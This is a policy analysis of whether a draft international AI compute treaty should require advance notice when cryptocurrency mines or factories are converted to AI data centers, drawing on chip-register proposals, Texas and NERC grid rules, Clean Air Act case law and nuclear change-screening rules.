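# When converting an industrial site to AI computing should require notice under a treaty

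## How a mine or factory becomes an AI site

No treaty yet limits or monitors the computing behind artificial intelligence (AI), but researchers have drafted several that would. Most of the drafts focus on hardware, because training a large AI model takes thousands of specialized processors, which only a handful of companies can make and which must be housed where a great deal of electricity is available. Under the usual proposal, each country would report where its AI chips are, and inspectors would check the reports. An *AI chip* is a processor that can train or run AI models at scale, such as Nvidia's data-center graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs).

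When a treaty starts, monitoring depends mainly on these reports, or declarations. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals and expect most existing computing capacity to come under monitoring because governments declare it. Satellites, informants and electricity records then help find undeclared capacity. Scher and Thiergart (2024), both researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describe a similar sequence in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Self-reports and inspections first establish where the chips are at one moment, then cameras or mechanisms on the chips make sure they stay there. The *register* is the resulting list of AI chips and sites, which a country gives the treaty body and updates at fixed intervals.

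A register records where AI chips already are. It is much less useful for identifying sites that are about to receive them, and a growing number of those sites were first used for something else. Since around 2020, companies have been converting cryptocurrency mines into AI data centers, and some of those mines were built on former industrial sites. Two of the largest American mines occupy the site of a former aluminum smelter in Rockdale, Texas, according to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) study *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024). Their operators estimate that each mine can require up to 500 megawatts (MW).

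### Why existing power matters

Getting electricity is now a slow part of building an AI data center. Connection requests from large users to ERCOT, the main Texas grid operator, rose from 63 gigawatts in 2024 to about 226 gigawatts by December 2025, roughly 73 percent of it for data centers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026). Ben Gagnon, who runs the former mining company Keel Infrastructure, says "Power is the constraint." A mine or a smelter already has a grid connection.

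Gagnon has a commercial interest here, since he has capacity to sell. Smolaks (2025), writing for the Uptime Institute, a data-center advisory firm, agrees in *Crypto mines are turning into AI factories* that already having power lets former miners move faster than most competitors, and adds that their tolerance for risk also helps. It is still unclear how much time a conversion saves over a new build, and Data Center Frontier's *Moses Lake Moves From Bitcoin to AI and HPC* treats Keel's first project, in Washington State, as a test still in progress.

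A conversion also gives outsiders less to notice than new construction does. Someone who builds an AI data center on farmland has to clear the land, bring in a power line and put up a substation, and a satellite can photograph all of it. At a mine, those things have been there for years. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites pick out data centers reliably only above about 10 MW, and mainly by their cooling plant. The evidence for that threshold is thin. It comes from one open-source image classifier, which found every facility above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it. Electricity records help even less. AI data centers draw a high, flat load around the clock, unlike offices and shops, but mines do too, so a utility may see little change when a 50 MW mine becomes a 50 MW AI site.

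Some signs of conversion are still visible from above, including new cooling equipment and building work. Meter readings may also help, since many miners switch off when electricity is expensive and an operator serving AI customers would be less willing to. A load that stopped dipping at peak hours could therefore suggest a conversion, though this is an inference and not a tested method.

Small sites matter too, because AI developers are getting better at splitting one training run across several locations. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a 100,000-chip run spread across twenty data centers of 5,000 chips each. A site of that size needs only 6 or 7 MW, and many mines draw several times as much. They therefore suggest that a treaty might also register data centers that have no AI chips but could later take them, perhaps every one drawing more than 1 MW.

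However, Koopmanschap and Barten mainly recommend tracking the chips first and the buildings second. More than 80 percent of data-center electricity goes to work other than AI, so a rule covering every large data center would mostly send inspectors to places of no interest, some of them running classified government networks. That objection applies more strongly to factories and mines, and it is a good reason to keep a notice rule narrow. It is a weaker reason to have no rule, since they estimate that between hundreds of thousands and millions of AI chips have no publicly known owner.

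### What a mine has and what an AI hall needs

A Bitcoin mine is a large collection of machines that feed trial numbers into a hash function, a formula whose output nobody can predict without running it. The first miner to find an output that begins with enough zeros earns new coins. Miners first used ordinary computers and then GPUs, but since 2013 they have moved to *mining ASICs* (application-specific integrated circuits), chips that can only compute these hashes and are therefore useless for AI. EIA found that individual sites can run 10,000 to 20,000 mining machines, and the largest as many as 100,000.

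Mining is repeated guessing, which explains most of the unusual features of a mining site. Each machine works alone and sends almost nothing to the others, so the network can be light. If the power fails, the owner loses only the coins the machines would have earned in the meantime. Smolaks reports that most mines therefore lack spare power and cooling equipment and have no batteries or generators. Many do without standard racks, the tall metal frames that hold servers in a data center, and some mining machines stand outdoors under a roof. Miners can also earn money by agreeing to interruptions. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, had enlisted large industrial users to cut up to 1,530 MW of consumption at peak times, and miners were major participants.

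Anyone can check a hash almost instantly, so an operator who says that a hall is mining cryptocurrency can, in principle, prove it to an inspector. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) identifies mining as the most prominent use of computing whose outputs a verifier can confirm with near-certainty without repeating the work.

When a developer trains a large model in an AI hall, thousands of chips work on one problem and constantly exchange partial results, so the links between them matter nearly as much as the chips. Google trained its Gemini models on groups of 4,096 chips, each group joined by a dedicated high-speed network. Scher and Thiergart propose slowing these links as a control. A block of 128 chips with a very slow outside connection could still answer users' questions but would be of little use in a large training run.

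Chips connected by fast links are best packed close together, which raises the *rack power density*, the electrical power that one rack draws. Nvidia's current rack-scale systems draw 130 kilowatts (kW) or more. Recent mining machines draw about 3 to 5 kW each, so one AI rack uses as much power as 25 to 40 of them. Removing that much heat from one rack requires piping liquid directly to the chips. Because the equipment is expensive and customers expect it to keep running, operators also want a steadier power supply, with backup that a mine never had.

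A converted mine keeps its land, industrial zoning, grid connection and relationship with the utility. It generally does not keep its cooling, internal power distribution, network, backup or mining machines. Keel's project at Moses Lake, in central Washington, is an extreme case because the company demolished the building after mining stopped on April 28, 2026. The new 18 MW data center, due in 2027, will use the same six-acre plot and electricity supply as the old mine.

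Other sites need less conversion. Smolaks notes that many miners already knew GPUs from mining and that some had begun renting them out for research before the AI boom. Such a site might need little building work, and the only visible change might be who uses the processors. Some former miners buy AI chips and rent them out by the hour. Others act only as *host*, running the building, power and cooling, while a *tenant* occupies the space and often owns the chips. A state that has to report such a site may find that the company on the power contract doesn't know what the tenant has installed.

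### How many sites there are

The best public count of American cryptocurrency mines is EIA's, from early 2024. It identified 137 sites and established the maximum electricity use of 101 of them, which totaled 10,275 MW, or about 100 MW each. (Koopmanschap and Barten attribute the total to all 137 sites, which understates the average by about a quarter.) EIA compiled the list from trade publications, company reports, news articles and miners' letters to members of Congress. It planned to replace these sources with a mandatory survey, but withdrew the survey on March 1, 2024 after mining companies took legal action. The Congressional Research Service reports that EIA had not tried again as of April 2026. The United States would therefore enter a treaty without an official list of the sites most likely to convert.

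The list is also out of date, because many of the owners are leaving mining. Protos (2026), a cryptocurrency news site, counts five companies that have moved toward AI over the past year, among them Core Scientific, which expects its hosted mining to end by December 31, 2026, and Keel, which has now shut all four of its US mines. Riot Platforms has moved partway. BTC-ECHO's *Bitcoin gegen KI* (2026) reports that Riot has leased 1,151 MW of data-center capacity, including 910 MW at Corsicana, Texas, to an unnamed AI company for 15 years, while its Bitcoin production in the third quarter rose 16 percent from a year earlier. A *mixed site* is a place where AI chips and another industrial load, usually mining, share one power connection.

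### From megawatts to chips

Miners describe their sites in megawatts, while an AI treaty would count computing capacity. The common unit for capacity is the *H100-equivalent*. It equals the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a data-center GPU that performs 989 trillion operations a second in half precision, a compact number format common in AI work. A chip with twice that speed counts as two H100-equivalents.

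To convert between chips and power, Scher and Thiergart use Nvidia's datasheet for its H100 server to estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW. That is 1.3 kW per chip, including the rest of the server. Koopmanschap and Barten round down to about 1 kW. Cooling adds to the power draw. Keel expects its new sites to draw 1.15 to 1.35 times the power their computers use, which would mean about 1.5 to 1.75 kW per H100. From here on, this report uses 1.3 kW of site power per H100, which is accurate enough to judge the size of a site but too coarse for an inspector checking whether a few hundred chips are missing.

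The rate also goes out of date because newer chips do more with each kilowatt. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that performance per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year, or roughly four in three years. The last column below applies that fourfold gain to the same amount of power.

| Site or amount | Power | H100-equivalents at 1.3 kW each | Same power, chips four times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
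| Lowest threshold among the proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare | 21 kW | 16 | 64 |
| Moses Lake, Washington | 18 MW | 14,000 | 55,000 |
| Average mine in EIA's count | 102 MW | 78,000 | 310,000 |
| One of the Rockdale mines, at its maximum | 500 MW | 385,000 | 1.5 million |
| Riot's lease at Corsicana | 910 MW | 700,000 | 2.8 million |
| All 101 mines with known maximum use | 10,275 MW | 7.9 million | 32 million |

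The bottom row is an upper limit because it assumes that every mine converts completely. It is still large compared with the 20.2 million frontier AI chips of all makes that the research group Epoch AI has counted worldwide. The top row shows that an operator could cross the strictest proposed threshold with one five-thousandth of an average mine's power.

An operator who replaces three-year-old AI chips with new ones can quadruple a site's computing capacity without using more power or altering the building. Most people would call that a *routine refresh*, meaning the replacement of equipment with newer equipment that does the same job, with no change in the site's purpose. A cryptocurrency miner who replaces old ASICs with faster ones is also doing a routine refresh, and an AI treaty has no reason to cover it. A *change of use* occurs when a site built for another purpose starts to run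 AI chips, in all or part of the site. A company can do this by installing a few racks of AI chips in a working mine, or by demolishing the mine and building a new facility there.

Inspectors learn of a change from a register update only after it has happened, but an *advance notice* reaches them a set number of days before. That lead time matters for some checks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests borrowing the International Atomic Energy Agency's practice of verifying a facility's design, so that nobody can build a data center with hidden rooms for undeclared chips. Inspectors can do this far more easily while the walls are still open. But each notice takes the operator time and may reveal commercial plans, and if operators had to send one for every delivery of servers, the treaty body would soon stop reading them.

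A drafter therefore has to choose a *trigger*, the event or measured value that makes a notice due. The obvious candidates are new processors, building work, a new tenant and a rising share of power going to AI. Which of these should oblige a state to send a notice when the site already has its power?

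## What AI computing rules and draft treaties already ask

No treaty in force requires a country to give notice when a mine or factory becomes an AI site. The closest thing to a negotiation is a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI that the United States and China agreed to hold in September 2026. They also agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which differ mainly in what they call the dialogue. The United States calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after President Trump's preferred term for AI, and China calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

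Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on November 19 that its aims were to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and open the incident channel, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Afterwards, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). None of this would oblige either country to declare a chip or a building. Chips remain a trade dispute. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department announced that exporters would need licenses to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries, to stop Chinese firms from using them through data centers there. HeadTopics'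 *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* notes that neither Trump's opening remarks to Xi nor China's account of the meeting mentioned AI chips.

Anyone drafting a notice rule today therefore has to work from proposals and from a few American rules that are no longer in use.

### The MIRI draft

The fullest proposal is the complete treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which MIRI published in November. It would ban AI training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Scher and colleagues call these thresholds best guesses and accept that no government is ready to sign.

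Most of the duties apply to a *covered chip cluster*, which is any set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity or more than 1,280 gigabytes (GB) of accelerator memory (the fast memory attached to each chip), the amount that 16 H100s hold. Chips belong to the same set if they are in the same place, if the machines holding them exchange more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work together on one job. Two of Nvidia's standard eight-chip H100 servers are exactly at the limit and so are not covered, but adding a third in the same building makes all three a covered cluster.

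The memory test could cover some old cryptocurrency mines. Scher and colleagues leave room to count hardware that wasn't designed for AI but could be used for it, and some miners still have halls of graphics cards. On a strict reading, 161 cards with 8 GB each would exceed the limit, so a GPU mine might have to register even if it had never run an AI model. Mining ASICs don't count toward a cluster, however many there are.

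Scher and colleagues chose a threshold of 16 H100s mainly because of the time a violator would need. Running at half their top speed on 8-bit numbers, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Few private individuals own that many, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues also say they stopped at 16 partly because inspectors would find lower thresholds increasingly hard to enforce.

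Each country would have 120 days from the treaty's start to gather its covered chip clusters into declared facilities and submit its register. The register gives the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the links between them. The country must update it at least every 90 days. It must also give the treaty body 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, at home or abroad, and wait for approval. Monitoring of new chips starts at the factory and continues until they are installed in a declared cluster. A broken chip counts as working until the treaty body certifies its destruction.

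The 120-day deadline looks optimistic even by the paper's own account. Its appendix on finding existing chips allows 100 days to bring every cluster above 100 H100-equivalents under monitoring, and two years for the smallest clusters.

Countries would also aim to keep AI chips apart from other computer hardware in declared facilities, because mixing them makes it harder to check what the AI chips are doing. Read literally, this discourages continuing cryptocurrency mining in the same facility as AI chips, but it doesn't apply to AI chips that share a grid connection with a smelter, since smelting equipment isn't computer hardware. Separation is only an aim, and Scher and colleagues concede that it might cause more inconvenience than it saves.

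### What happens before the chips arrive

Almost all of these duties apply only when AI chips are involved. If the treaty had been in force in April 2026, when Keel stopped mining at Moses Lake, neither demolishing the mine nor building the new data center would have required notice. Articles V to VII, which cover chips and the facilities that hold them, contain no duty to report building work, new cooling or a lease to an AI company. The first notice would have been due 14 days before AI chips were shipped to the site, when the building was probably close to finished.

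The draft's rule on repurposing applies to chip factories. If an owner closes or repurposes a monitored factory, the treaty body oversees the process and then stops monitoring it. The draft also requires authorization to sell advanced computer chips to countries outside the treaty. Its definition of these chips starts at the 28-nanometer generation of manufacturing, so it includes modern mining ASICs. A mining company could therefore need approval to sell its used ASICs to those countries but not to replace them with an AI hall.

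Scher and colleagues discuss conversions as a way of hiding chips. They suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminum smelter to check that nobody has secretly converted it into a data center. In their timetable, the search for undeclared sites reaches smelters, desalination plants and other heavy users of electricity within ten days of the treaty's start. This search could find conversions that had already happened, but it wouldn't help much with later ones unless inspectors repeated the visits.

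The low cluster threshold is sensible for finding chips, but it doesn't reveal much about what is happening to a site either. At 1.3 kW per chip, an 18 MW site could power about 13,800 H100s. Its operator would pass the threshold of 16 after using 21 kW, or about 0.1 percent of the site's power. Once the first few servers are on the register, growth from 17 chips to 13,800 would appear as a series of transfer notices and quarterly updates. A long-established AI data center doing a routine refresh would file the same forms.

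A full site of that size could do a lot of computing between two updates. Its 13,800 chips would need about 20 hours to reach 10²⁴ operations, on the same assumptions that give 16 chips two years. Declared chips would be under continuous monitoring, so the gap between updates matters mostly if something has gone wrong with the declaration.

The treaty body could partly solve this problem by using its power to approve each transfer. If it refused to let chips go to a building that its inspectors hadn't seen, operators would soon learn to ask for a visit early. But the treaty body might not adopt this practice, and 14 days is very little time to inspect a large building and install cameras. Late inspection could also hurt the owner, because under the draft's plan for consolidating chips, a facility's chips have to go elsewhere if inspectors can't adequately secure or monitor it. An owner who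 learned two weeks before delivery that a building was unsuitable would already have paid for it.

### Thresholds in other proposals

Other proposals would exempt more small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits on computing speed in two of them, *A Narrow Path* (2025) by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* (2025) by Anthony Aguirre. Both require a license above a lower limit and prohibit anyone from exceeding an upper one. The table converts these limits into chips and megawatts, again at 1.3 kW per H100.

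| Limit | Operations a second | H100-equivalents | Site power | Share of an 18 MW site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, monitoring | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 16 | 21 kW | 0.1% |
| Miotti, license | 10¹⁷ | 101 | 0.13 MW | 0.7% |
| Aguirre, license | 10¹⁸ | 1,010 | 1.3 MW | 7% |
| Miotti, ban | 10¹⁹ | 10,100 | 13 MW | 73% |
| Aguirre, ban | 10²⁰ | 101,000 | 131 MW | More than seven such sites |

The highest limit is more than 6,000 times the lowest. A full conversion at Moses Lake would need a license under either of the other two proposals, and it would exceed Miotti's upper limit. The average mine in EIA's count would stay below Aguirre's limit if it were filled with H100s.

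These conversions assume that the proposals count 16-bit (half-precision) operations. Koopmanschap and Barten give the speeds without a number format, and an H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers. If Miotti and Aguirre meant 8-bit operations, the chip counts and megawatts in their rows would be half as large. Scher and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by also defining capacity as speed multiplied by the number of bits. An H100's capacity is then 989 trillion times 16, or 15,824 trillion, and its 8-bit speed gives the same result.

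After a fourfold gain in chip efficiency, 33 MW would be enough to reach 10²⁰ operations a second. The same limit in operations would then apply to many more converted mines than it does now. A limit in megawatts would have the opposite problem, because sites below it could do more computing every year.

### Two American rules

The US government has written two reporting rules for large concentrations of AI chips. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set a reporting threshold for clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second and with networking faster than 100 gigabits a second. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes this as a duty on companies that provide computing infrastructure as a service. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

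In half precision, that threshold is again about 101,000 H100s, or 131 MW for a single cluster. Most mines could have converted completely to H100s without reaching it. Both conditions had to be met, so an operator with slower links between machines would not have had to report, however many chips it had. Under the MIRI draft, putting the chips in one building is enough. Ansari takes the order as evidence that governments can administer reports of this kind, but adds that nobody has tested how accurate the reports would be if a company were trying to cheat. The order lasted only fifteen months, so it is weak evidence even that governments can administer them.

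The second rule came closer to requiring notice for sites. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which rationed exports of advanced AI chips by country. Companies that met strict security conditions could gain a status called validated end user, which spared them a separate license for each shipment. Holders of the broadest version of this status had to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries, and 60 days' notice of "any planned construction or installations of data centers" in a country they had not named before.

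The second part is an advance notice of building work, which could fall due long before any chips arrived but was required only when a company expanded into a new country. A company that converted a mine in a country where it had never operated would have had to file a notice, but a second conversion in the same country would not have required one. BIS would have learned of that second site from the report each holder had to file every February and August, which listed its chips by facility and accounted for any it had lost, moved or resold.

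Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), a law firm's guide for data-center companies, explains that the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. As of February 24, 2026, the administration had not rescinded it, and the text remained in the federal regulations. It is unclear whether the export restrictions of November 2026 have changed that.

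BIS guidance also covers the site itself. According to Morgan Lewis, BIS told chip exporters in May 2025 to be suspicious if a data center cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling and space to run the chips it has ordered. BIS also recommended closer scrutiny of data centers of 10 MW or more. A half-converted mine would have ample power but very little cooling, so an exporter who asked about both might discover the conversion before shipping the chips. But the guidance concerns exports, and it relies on sellers to ask these questions.

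### Whether tracking chips is enough

A treaty arguably doesn't need site notices. A mine can't train an AI model until somebody brings AI chips to it. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors track every new chip from the factory to a monitored facility, no new chips can reach a hidden site. Inspectors then need to search for hidden sites only once, when the treaty starts. An empty hall with a large grid connection would be harmless, and requiring notice of it would take up the owner's time and reduce their privacy without any benefit.

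Tracking on that scale is plausible because so few companies make the essential parts. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all the leading processors, and three companies make the special memory they need. If inspectors couldn't monitor a factory, the treaty body could halt its production of AI chips. This is why Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking to keep working even if a treaty eventually has to control quite small amounts of computing.

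The argument is weakest for chips that companies have already sold. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in its count to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that much of the remainder is traceable too, but that would still leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Whoever has those chips must put them somewhere, and a million H100s would need about 1.3 gigawatts, as much power as thirteen average American mines.

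A notice rule would make things harder for an operator with smuggled chips, even though that operator won't file a notice. Without the rule, stripping out a mine and installing liquid cooling is lawful, and inspectors who see the work in a satellite image have no particular reason to ask about it. If notice were required, the unreported work would itself be a breach, and inspectors could ask for an explanation before anyone had found a chip. The rule helps only if somebody notices the work, which is less likely at small sites. It also becomes less useful over time, because AI chips usually have a working life of only a few years and, if tracking works, the untraced ones will gradually wear out or become obsolete. If untraced chips were the only reason for a site notice, the rule should probably have an expiry date.

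Tracking will also have errors. Nobody has run such a system, so the rate here is invented, but if it lost one chip in a hundred from a stock of 20.2 million, about 200,000 would be missing, enough to fill two or three average mines. Ansari notes that today's export controls give governments no way to detect chips diverted through third countries. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that diverting chips in transit gets easier as the number a cheat needs gets smaller, and they leave open how the United States and China would check each other's tracking. A site notice would help because it rests on different evidence, such as building contracts and power agreements. If a country reported a new 18 MW AI hall and a year later its register still showed no chips going there, inspectors would have a specific discrepancy to investigate.

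Early warning is useful even if nobody cheats, and for that reason it is probably the best argument for a site notice.

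## How other rules separate replacement from reportable change

An operator required to give early warning has to know which changes to report. Regulators in other fields have dealt with this for decades, because power stations, reactors and buildings need constant upkeep and inspectors don't want a report on every new valve. Some of their distinctions between replacement and reportable change have lasted, while others have ended in court or in a diplomatic dispute.

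### Grid rules for computing sites

The newest rules come from the American power grid and were written with mine conversions in mind. They address what happens when the voltage on a line dips for a fraction of a second. A data center may disconnect itself or switch to its batteries, which leaves the grid with too much power. *NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026) reports that on July 22, 2026, about 3.8 gigawatts of data-center demand dropped off the network of Dominion, a Virginia utility, after a fault that had cleared as expected. The ability to stay connected through such a dip is called *ride-through*. It depends on a site's power supplies and settings, so a mine that becomes an AI data center may behave differently even if it draws the same power.

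The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, uses the term "qualified change" for changes that need a new review. NERC's *Comment Report* (2022) proposed the term to replace "material modification". *FAC-002-4* (2022), a NERC standard for connecting new facilities, requires each planning coordinator (the organization that plans the grid for a region) to publish its own definition, so there is no single definition for the continent.

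On May 4, 2026, NERC asked the coordinators to widen those definitions. Its alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), lists growth in a computing load, changes to its settings or equipment, and "repurposing of computational load for a significantly different application." A footnote gives the example of turning a data warehouse or crypto mining facility into an AI training facility. This is probably the closest any regulator has come to naming the conversion for which an AI treaty would require notice.

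NERC states that nobody will face penalties for ignoring the alert's recommended actions. Utilities only had to acknowledge the alert by May 11 and report their progress by August 3. NERC also doesn't explain how different an application must be to count as "significantly" different. A move from mining to AI training clearly qualifies, but a move from answering users' questions to training may not. The wording also applies only to loads that are already computing, so it doesn't cover a smelter that becomes an AI hall.

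In *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees NERC, ordered NERC to file binding standards for computing loads by December 31, 2026. Under the August draft that Meier summarizes, planning coordinators would still write their own definitions of a qualified change. Owners would report how much of a site is information technology and what they expect to use it for. They would update this report at least every 13 months and after each qualified change. An update after a change would not restart the 13-month period. A treaty that combined a register with event-based notices would need a similar rule, or an operator could use one small notice to put off the next full report.

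The draft applies only to sites of 50 MW or more, connected at 100 kilovolts or above. In May, NERC had been considering 20 MW and 60 kilovolts. At 1.3 kW per chip, 50 MW would power about 38,000 H100s and 20 MW about 15,000. Both thresholds are far too high for the treaty proposals, and Keel's 18 MW site at Moses Lake would fall below either. Regional definitions are also a poor model for a treaty. If each government decided for itself what counted as a change, two could convert identical mines and only one would have to give notice.

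### The Texas lines at 75 MW and 50 percent

On July 9, 2026, Texas's Public Utility Commission approved the definitions in ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026). A Large Load is a single site with a peak demand of at least 75 MW. A Large Load is also a Large Computational Load if at least 50 percent of its demand comes from computing, "such as data centers and cryptocurrency mining facilities."

The definition puts mines and data centers in one class, so a mine that converts completely stays in the same class. The 50 percent threshold works better for a factory, but it still allows a large conversion first. The owner of a 500 MW smelter could devote almost 250 MW to AI, enough for about 190,000 H100s, without the site becoming a Large Computational Load. The definition also doesn't set a period for measuring computing's share of demand. If the smelting lines stopped for a month of repairs, computing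 might briefly make up most of the site's demand even though no one had installed more chips.

The class matters because of NOGRR282, a second rule that the commission approved the same day. It requires Large Computational Loads to ride through specified dips. The rule, as set out in ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026), exempts sites that were running or had reached certain contract milestones by November 14, 2025. A site loses the exemption if it makes one kind of modification, which the rule defines by reference to ERCOT's planning guide. The guide's July 2026 edition, *Large Load Additions at New or Modification of Existing Load Interconnection(s)* (2026), describes this as a modification that increases the site's peak demand by 75 MW or more.

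A miner could therefore replace every ASIC with AI chips, keep drawing the same power and remain exempt. On a literal reading, the miner could also add 70 MW one year and 70 MW the next without losing the exemption, because the clause measures each modification separately. The rule is reasonable for managing grid load, but it does not work as a test for conversion, because the main reason for choosing a mine is its existing grid connection.

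The exemption date is better designed. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, first asked for January 1, 2027, and later for June 30, 2026, while the power company Vistra suggested July 10, 2026. The commission kept November 14, 2025, the date of the proposal's first impact analysis, so operators who read the proposal could not escape the rule by hurrying to connect. Treaty drafters would have the same reason to set a baseline date before negotiations become public.

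ERCOT has proposed a partial remedy for the conversion gap. Under the *TAC Report* (2026), the owner of an existing Large Computational Load (LCL) would need a review before any modification that materially changes the load's electrical behavior in a way that might affect ride-through, "even if the size of the LCL remains unchanged." The owner would submit a simulation of the altered site, with test results from before and after the change overlaid. ERCOT would have ten business days to respond and could take up to twenty more. It could approve the change, approve it subject to further study, or reject it.

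ERCOT's technical advisory committee backed the proposal on August 26, 2026, but the proposal still needed the commission's approval. Even with that approval, ERCOT could reject a change only at a site already subject to the ride-through requirements. A mine that converted with its power unchanged, and so kept its exemption, would still be reviewed, but the worst outcome would apparently be a further study.

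Wicks (2026), in *PGRR Comments*, objected on behalf of Hut 8, a company that develops power and computing sites. He argued that ERCOT might require a new approval whenever an owner changed a facility's purpose, which he called "an egregious overreach." He also warned that owners would withhold accurate information if submitting it could trigger a new study. Kang (2026), in *PGRR Comments*, answered for ERCOT that the review would cover only material future changes and leave existing operations alone. When the Data Center Coalition asked ERCOT to give up its power to reject changes, Kang (2026), in *PGRR144*, replied that an owner whose change failed the review could keep the current configuration.

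That answer suits an owner who asks first, but it is not much help to one who has already sold the mining machines and emptied the hall. This is a reason to set the deadline early. Wicks's point about honesty applies to a treaty too. If a notice froze a project for months, operators would try hard to describe conversions as upkeep.

Wicks also predicted that older GPUs would move to cheap sites without backup power, where their electrical behavior would be much like that of mining machines. If he is right, electrical behavior will become a less reliable sign of what a site is doing. The air-products company Air Liquide complained about false alarms, opposing the proposal because ordinary factories would also have to supply detailed electrical models.

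### Routine replacement under the Clean Air Act

American air-pollution law has a much longer record of this kind of dispute. Since 1977, anyone building a large new source of pollution has needed a permit and modern controls. Congress let existing plants operate without them until the owner made a modification, which the statute defines as "any physical change in, or change in the method of operation of" a plant that increases its emissions. Read literally, this definition could cover a new pump, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a regulation that excluded "routine maintenance, repair and replacement" but did not define the phrase.

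The owner first judges whether its project is routine. If it thinks so, it can go ahead, though EPA may disagree years later. An unsure owner can ask EPA or the state for a ruling. The owner must get any required permit before construction.

The leading case concerned Wisconsin Electric's coal plant at Port Washington. In the late 1980s, the company wanted to replace worn-out steam drums and air heaters so the units could run about twenty more years. EPA weighed the work's nature, extent, purpose, frequency and cost, and concluded that it was not routine. Neither EPA nor the company could find a comparable renovation at any other power station. A federal appeals court agreed with EPA in 1990, and these factors became the standard test.

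The test makes sense for one extraordinary project, but companies found it hard to apply in advance. In 1999, the government sued seven electric utilities over work that some of them had finished many years before. In one case, a court in Ohio ruled in 2003 that eleven projects at a single plant, the earliest from 1984, had not been routine. Courts also disagreed about whether work had to be routine for the industry or for the individual boiler. Utilities argued that companies across the industry often replaced boiler tubes, while EPA answered that the owner of any one boiler might do it only once in the boiler's life.

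Under an AI treaty, it would be a serious mistake for inspectors to judge whether a replacement is routine by what other companies are doing. Replacing mining machines with AI chips was unusual in 2020 and is now common among large miners, so conversions would become exempt as they became more frequent.

In October 2003, EPA issued a rule that would have replaced judgment with a numerical threshold. An owner could have treated a replacement as routine if the new part did the same job, the work cost no more than 20 percent of the cost of replacing the whole process unit, and the unit kept its basic design and stayed within its emission limits. A company could have worked this out from its own accounts before starting, but an owner who met the test could also have increased emissions without a permit. A federal appeals court suspended the rule before it took effect and struck it down in March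 2006, in *New York v. EPA*, holding that Congress had meant "any physical change" to cover changes of every size that increased emissions.

If a treaty required notice of "any" conversion, the treaty body might later have trouble exempting small ones, so exemptions belong in the treaty itself. Cost is a poor stand-in for the thing being regulated, and it would work especially badly for AI sites. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, the owner of a hypothetical mine that would cost $100 million to rebuild could install 640 H100s, 40 times the threshold in the MIRI draft, before spending 20 percent of the rebuilding cost. The owner of an established AI data center, however, would probably exceed 20 percent at every routine refresh, because chips account for so much of the cost.

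The law's emissions test has held up better. A project at an existing large plant generally needs a permit if it would raise emissions by a significant amount, which for sulfur dioxide is 40 tons a year. Owners must also count other increases and decreases at the plant over roughly the previous five years. This is a *look-back rule*, which adds up all changes over a set period so that several small steps count as one. EPA also tells owners to combine projects that are substantially related, though it presumes that projects three or more years apart are separate.

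The measurement period can decide a case. Between 1988 and 2000, Duke Energy replaced or redesigned 29 sets of boiler tubes so that its coal units could run for more hours a day. The company argued that it had not modified the units because they emitted no more per hour than before. In 2007 the Supreme Court rejected this argument and allowed EPA to count emissions by the year. The same choice between measures would arise at a cryptocurrency mine that used to switch off when electricity was expensive. After conversion, its yearly consumption might rise while its peak demand stayed the same. ERCOT's 75 MW threshold is based on peak demand, so it would not capture that increase.

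### Self-screening at American reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American power reactors, and operators change something at them almost daily. Under 10 CFR 50.59, operators sort these changes themselves. They compare each proposed change with the plant's safety analysis report, which describes the plant and analyzes the accidents it must withstand. If the change would not affect anything the report relies on, it needs no further evaluation at this stage. Operators check the remaining changes against eight criteria.

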